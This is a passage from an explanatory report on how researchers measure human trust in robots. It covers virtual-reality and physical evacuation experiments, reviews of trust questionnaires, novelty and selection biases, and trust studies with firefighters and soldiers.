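independent people, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in trust that lies between groups rather than within them. With $\rho = 0.1$, 100 nurses on four wards are worth about 29 independent nurses. The same number spread over 20 wards would be worth about 71. Adding wards helps much more than adding nurses, but each new ward may need another robot.

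### One evacuation in a building and in a headset

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested whether people behave the same way in virtual reality as in a building when a robot guides their evacuation. If they do, researchers can have much of the realism of a physical experiment without equipment such as smoke machines. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan in advance and so had less freedom to pick favourable comparisons afterwards.

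Researchers took an evacuation experiment from a real building and repeated it in a matching virtual one. In both versions, a person followed a robot to a location and sat down to read an article. A fire alarm sounded, and the robot tried to lead the person to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar exits were nearby. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot corresponded closely between the two versions.

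*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) probably describes the physical experiment. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during sessions with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. Overall, 95.28% followed the robot, which fits 101 people out of 106, so the calculation presumably leaves out six.

When nearly everyone follows the robot, a close match between the two versions is easier to get and less informative. Suppose 101 of 106 people followed in each version. The margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points, so the refusal rate could still be 5% in the building and 11% in virtual reality, about twice as high. People might also follow for different reasons, such as believing the alarm in one version and playing along in the other. The agreement on evacuation time and trust makes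 this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also used the virtual-reality data to predict people's paths through the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. A person walking at a metre per second covers that distance in about four thousandths of a second. The model was therefore probably predicting only a very short way ahead. If so, the result is better evidence of how people walk than of how they decide where to go.

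Research without robots gives some further support. *Using virtual reality to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations* compared a field experiment with a virtual one that used 360-degree video in a smartphone headset, and also found similar exit choices in both.

The validation supports using virtual reality in place of a staged alarm in a building. It doesn't establish that either resembles a real fire, because participants in both had signed up for research. It also didn't test a robot leading people towards visible danger, as the Merced robots did.

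It would be useful to repeat the comparison with a robot that makes mistakes. Earlier errors stopped many people from following the robot in the online mazes, but apparently not in the smoke-filled hallway at Georgia Tech. If people in headsets also followed despite the errors, the low realism of the mazes would probably explain the difference. If they stopped following, researchers would have found a case where virtual reality cannot replace a physical experiment.

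### Where researchers measure trust, and how

*Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a November 2025 review, gives the clearest count of settings and measures. It covers 47 papers from 2013 to 2024 on older adults' trust in robots that help through social interaction.

| | Papers out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Took place in a laboratory | About 23 |
| Had people meet a robot at home | 5 |
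| Used a physical robot | 23 |
| Used a simulation, pictures or videos | 13 |
| Used no robot at all | 11 |
| Used a validated questionnaire | 24 |
| Used questions written for the study | 18 |
| Used machine learning to assess trust | 2 |

Participants met a robot at home in only about 11% of the papers, although helping people at home is a main purpose of these robots. This figure doesn't cover all research on trust in robots, because the review left out areas such as self-driving cars, where month-long studies on public roads are easier to arrange.

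Researchers have studied clinicians even less. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, a 2026 review, found just three studies that met its criteria. One was the labour-ward experiment. Only one, at a nursing care clinic in Estonia, studied clinicians' trust after they had used a robot "in the wild".

A validated questionnaire is one that researchers have tested to check that it gives consistent results and measures what it should. The two most common ones in the older-adult review were designed to measure acceptance of technology, and the review counts them as proxies for trust. One version has 39 items, including "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice". Some studies used a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots in general. Someone can dislike robots and still judge correctly that a particular one is reliable, so general attitudes are a poor guide to whether people's trust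 matches a robot's reliability.

Few of the studies could track changes in trust. Of the 24 papers with validated questionnaires, 14 used them only after people had met the robot, and five used the same questionnaire before and after.

*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 26.5% of the papers it reviewed used custom questions, 23.5% combined several kinds of measure and 20.6% used validated tools. The combined measures included questionnaires before and after a task alongside records of behaviour. Because so many researchers write their own questions, a five out of seven in one experiment can't be compared directly with a five in another.

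Long questionnaires are also awkward in a workplace. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared two established scales with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage task, and the single question detected changes in trust about as well as the scales did. A nurse could answer one question at the end of each shift. But the scenarios contained distinct breaks in trust, so the result may not apply to a slow decline over months. A single question also can't distinguish doubts about a robot's skill from doubts about its purpose.

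How often researchers use a questionnaire doesn't show how well it predicts what people do. Individual experiments suggest that reported trust is a weak predictor. At the Harvard dormitories, trust correlated with helping at 0.38, so it accounted for only about 14% of the variation in helping ($0.38^2 \approx 0.14$). The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study reported less trust in wrong AI advice but still accepted half of it.

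Reliance doesn't depend on trust alone, so even a perfectly accurate trust questionnaire could predict it poorly. To predict whether a nurse will send the robot on a particular errand, researchers would do better to ask about that errand on that shift.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the percentage of people who follow a robot as a measure of both its usefulness and people's trust in it. But usefulness and trust do not always go together, as in the case of the driver lost at night.

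Wacquez and colleagues would like robots to estimate people's trust from their faces, voices and bodily signals as they work together. They cite a system that distinguished trust from mistrust with 84% accuracy using facial features, and others that reached 68% with heart signals and 69% with changes in the skin's electrical activity. If trust and mistrust were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so the last two figures are modest. Researchers usually fit their models of trust to people's own reports, so a robot that uses such a model predicts what people will say about their trust, which may not match what they will do.

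### When the robot is new

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that happens because something is new and fades as people get used to it. It can make a robot look more useful than it is. In an invented example, staff make 80 requests a day when a robot arrives and eventually settle at 20, with half of the excess disappearing each month. A trial of only the first month would record an average of about 63 requests a day, roughly three times the long-run figure. The enthusiastic early reports from Deaconess are a real example of why a robot shouldn't be judged by its first few months.

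With partly automated cars, unfamiliarity seems to have had the opposite effect on safety. Drivers in the first two Volvo groups were less distracted when they first used the automation than later in the month, so a short test would have observed them when they were most careful.

Even a first encounter can change people's opinions of a robot. The review of research with older adults describes an experiment in which trust and confidence in Baxter, a two-armed robot, were significantly higher after the study than before it. Participants may have learned good reasons to trust the robot, or they may have been relieved that it did nothing alarming. Researchers could find out whether the change lasts by asking them again after several weeks of use.

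### Pleasing the experimenter

People who volunteer for research often try to be helpful. The older-adult review describes a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment. They also saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that lead participants to behave as they think researchers want.

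This problem is worst when participants can easily guess which answer researchers want, as when a robot apologises and researchers immediately repeat the same trust questionnaire. It matters less when people do something they expect researchers to disapprove of. The Volvo drivers, for example, spent long periods distracted even though they had cameras in their cars. If they were trying to make a good impression, they were probably even less attentive when they weren't being recorded.

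Studying people who haven't signed up removes most of the pressure to help with research. Most lone students at the Harvard dormitories still let in the robot carrying cookies, so a wish to help with research can't be the only reason people do what robots ask. Field studies can bring other pressures. For example, a nurse may not feel free to call a robot useless when the manager has just bought it.

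### Willing users

People who agree to test a robot are likely to be keener on robots than people who refuse. Suppose half the nurses in a hospital would use a robot for 60% of their errands and the other half for 10%, an average of 35%. If four out of five volunteers come from the keener half, a trial will find an average of 50%.

People who drop out can also distort the results. In the Estonian clinic, 20 healthcare workers answered questions before using the robot, but only five did so afterwards. The study found that trust had increased. It may have, but the average score can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If the 20 scores were split equally between 3, 4, 5 and 6, the average would be 4.5. If only the five people who had given a 6 answered again, with the same score, the average would rise to 6. Comparing each person's two answers would avoid this mistake, though five people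 would still be too few to say much about the other 15.

Participant selection also affects research on robots for older people. Many of the studies in the 2025 review recruited healthy older adults without age-related disabilities. A person who depends on a robot to eat has more to lose from the robot's failures, and from refusing its help, than someone who can easily cook dinner.

### Firefighters and soldiers

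Some researchers try to study experienced users doing realistic work while keeping control over the robot. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to do this with active firefighters in Austria. The project brought together roboticists, psychologists, the professional fire brigade in Graz and a manufacturer of firefighting equipment.

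Frering and colleagues planned a mobile robot with an arm to scout hazardous areas, clear debris from entrances, turn valves and move dangerous goods. The operator could control it remotely with some computer assistance or hand over parts of the task to it. The robot would estimate how reliably it could do each job, explain its estimate and suggest a change of control when the task was too hard.

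In one planned experiment, operators would drive the robot through courses with different obstacles, sometimes with faulty sensors. Researchers could produce errors when they needed them and study people with experience that student volunteers lack. The amount of work the operators chose to hand over to the robot would be a natural measure of their reliance on it.

The team wanted to measure trust without interrupting the task, since a firefighter who stops to fill in a questionnaire is no longer working realistically. Possible clues included reaction times, gaze, bodily signals and how people used the controls. Researchers could also review a video of the mission with the operator afterwards, which would help show whether a long look at the robot meant distrust or just a difficult obstacle. But by then the operator would know how the mission had ended, and might remember doubting a robot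 that failed more than they did at the time.

The 2022 paper mainly describes planned work, but it also reports an early study on a research robot, in which explaining motion-planning failures significantly improved both trust and task performance. The planned experiments with firefighters would be a harder test, because explanations that help in a quiet room may distract people during a fire.

The US military has also been measuring trust during exercises. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes work for a centre that the Department of Defense set up in 2023 to study calibrated trust. An Army laboratory collected interviews, questionnaires or other measures from more than 80 soldiers and developed a survey specifically for AI weapon systems.

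Only some of the soldiers took part in field exercises. The data came from simulations, engineering events, table-top exercises (in which people talk through a scenario) and force-on-force exercises (in which soldiers act as opposing sides). If the soldiers were spread evenly over these four settings, there would be only about 20 in each.

The most useful part of the design is that the field work came before the virtual experiment. Researchers joined soldiers on a live exercise with actual systems and recorded possible problems in how people and machines worked together. They then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. A problem seen once in the field may be an accident, but in the virtual version researchers can repeat it with different soldiers and change one thing at a time.

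In both settings, soldiers have less choice about using a robot than a nurse has about using a delivery robot, so samples of soldiers are less likely to be skewed towards people who like robots. But using a machine under orders is weak evidence of trust, and soldiers may hesitate to criticise equipment their superiors favour.

### Where theories should come from

Malte Jung and Pamela Hinds argued in *Robots in the Wild* (2018) that research on people and robots relied too heavily on laboratory encounters between one person and one robot. Robots were entering workplaces and other complicated social settings, and Jung and Hinds wanted theories based on what happens there. A theory based on pairs leaves out a colleague's warning, a dispute over who should charge the robot, or a manager's decision to buy it.

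Later reviews suggest that the imbalance has lasted. In the 2025 review, nearly all the experiments in which older adults met a robot involved one person and one robot. Wacquez and colleagues make a related criticism of research on trust repair. In a typical experiment, the researchers decide in advance when the robot will fail and what it will say next. A robot in a cafeteria would have to notice that it had lost someone's trust and choose a suitable response at the right time, and a scripted experiment can't show whether it could do either. Wacquez and colleagues recommend combining measurements with observation and interviews, partly to find out what people think the robot is and how far they trust the institution behind it.

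Controlled experiments are useful too. Field research is good at revealing influences that nobody thought to include in an experiment, but it often leaves several possible explanations, as it did at MultiCare. Interviews can show that nurses had several reasons for not using the robot, but not how much each one mattered. Some situations, such as using a guide robot during a building fire, are also too rare or too dangerous to study any other way.

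Researchers can also run controlled experiments outside the laboratory. A hospital could send its robot on a fixed daily run in some randomly chosen weeks and have nurses request it in the others. If nurses loaded the robot when it came on schedule but seldom requested it, forgetfulness would be a large part of the problem. If they let it leave empty on its scheduled runs, they probably had a reason not to use it.
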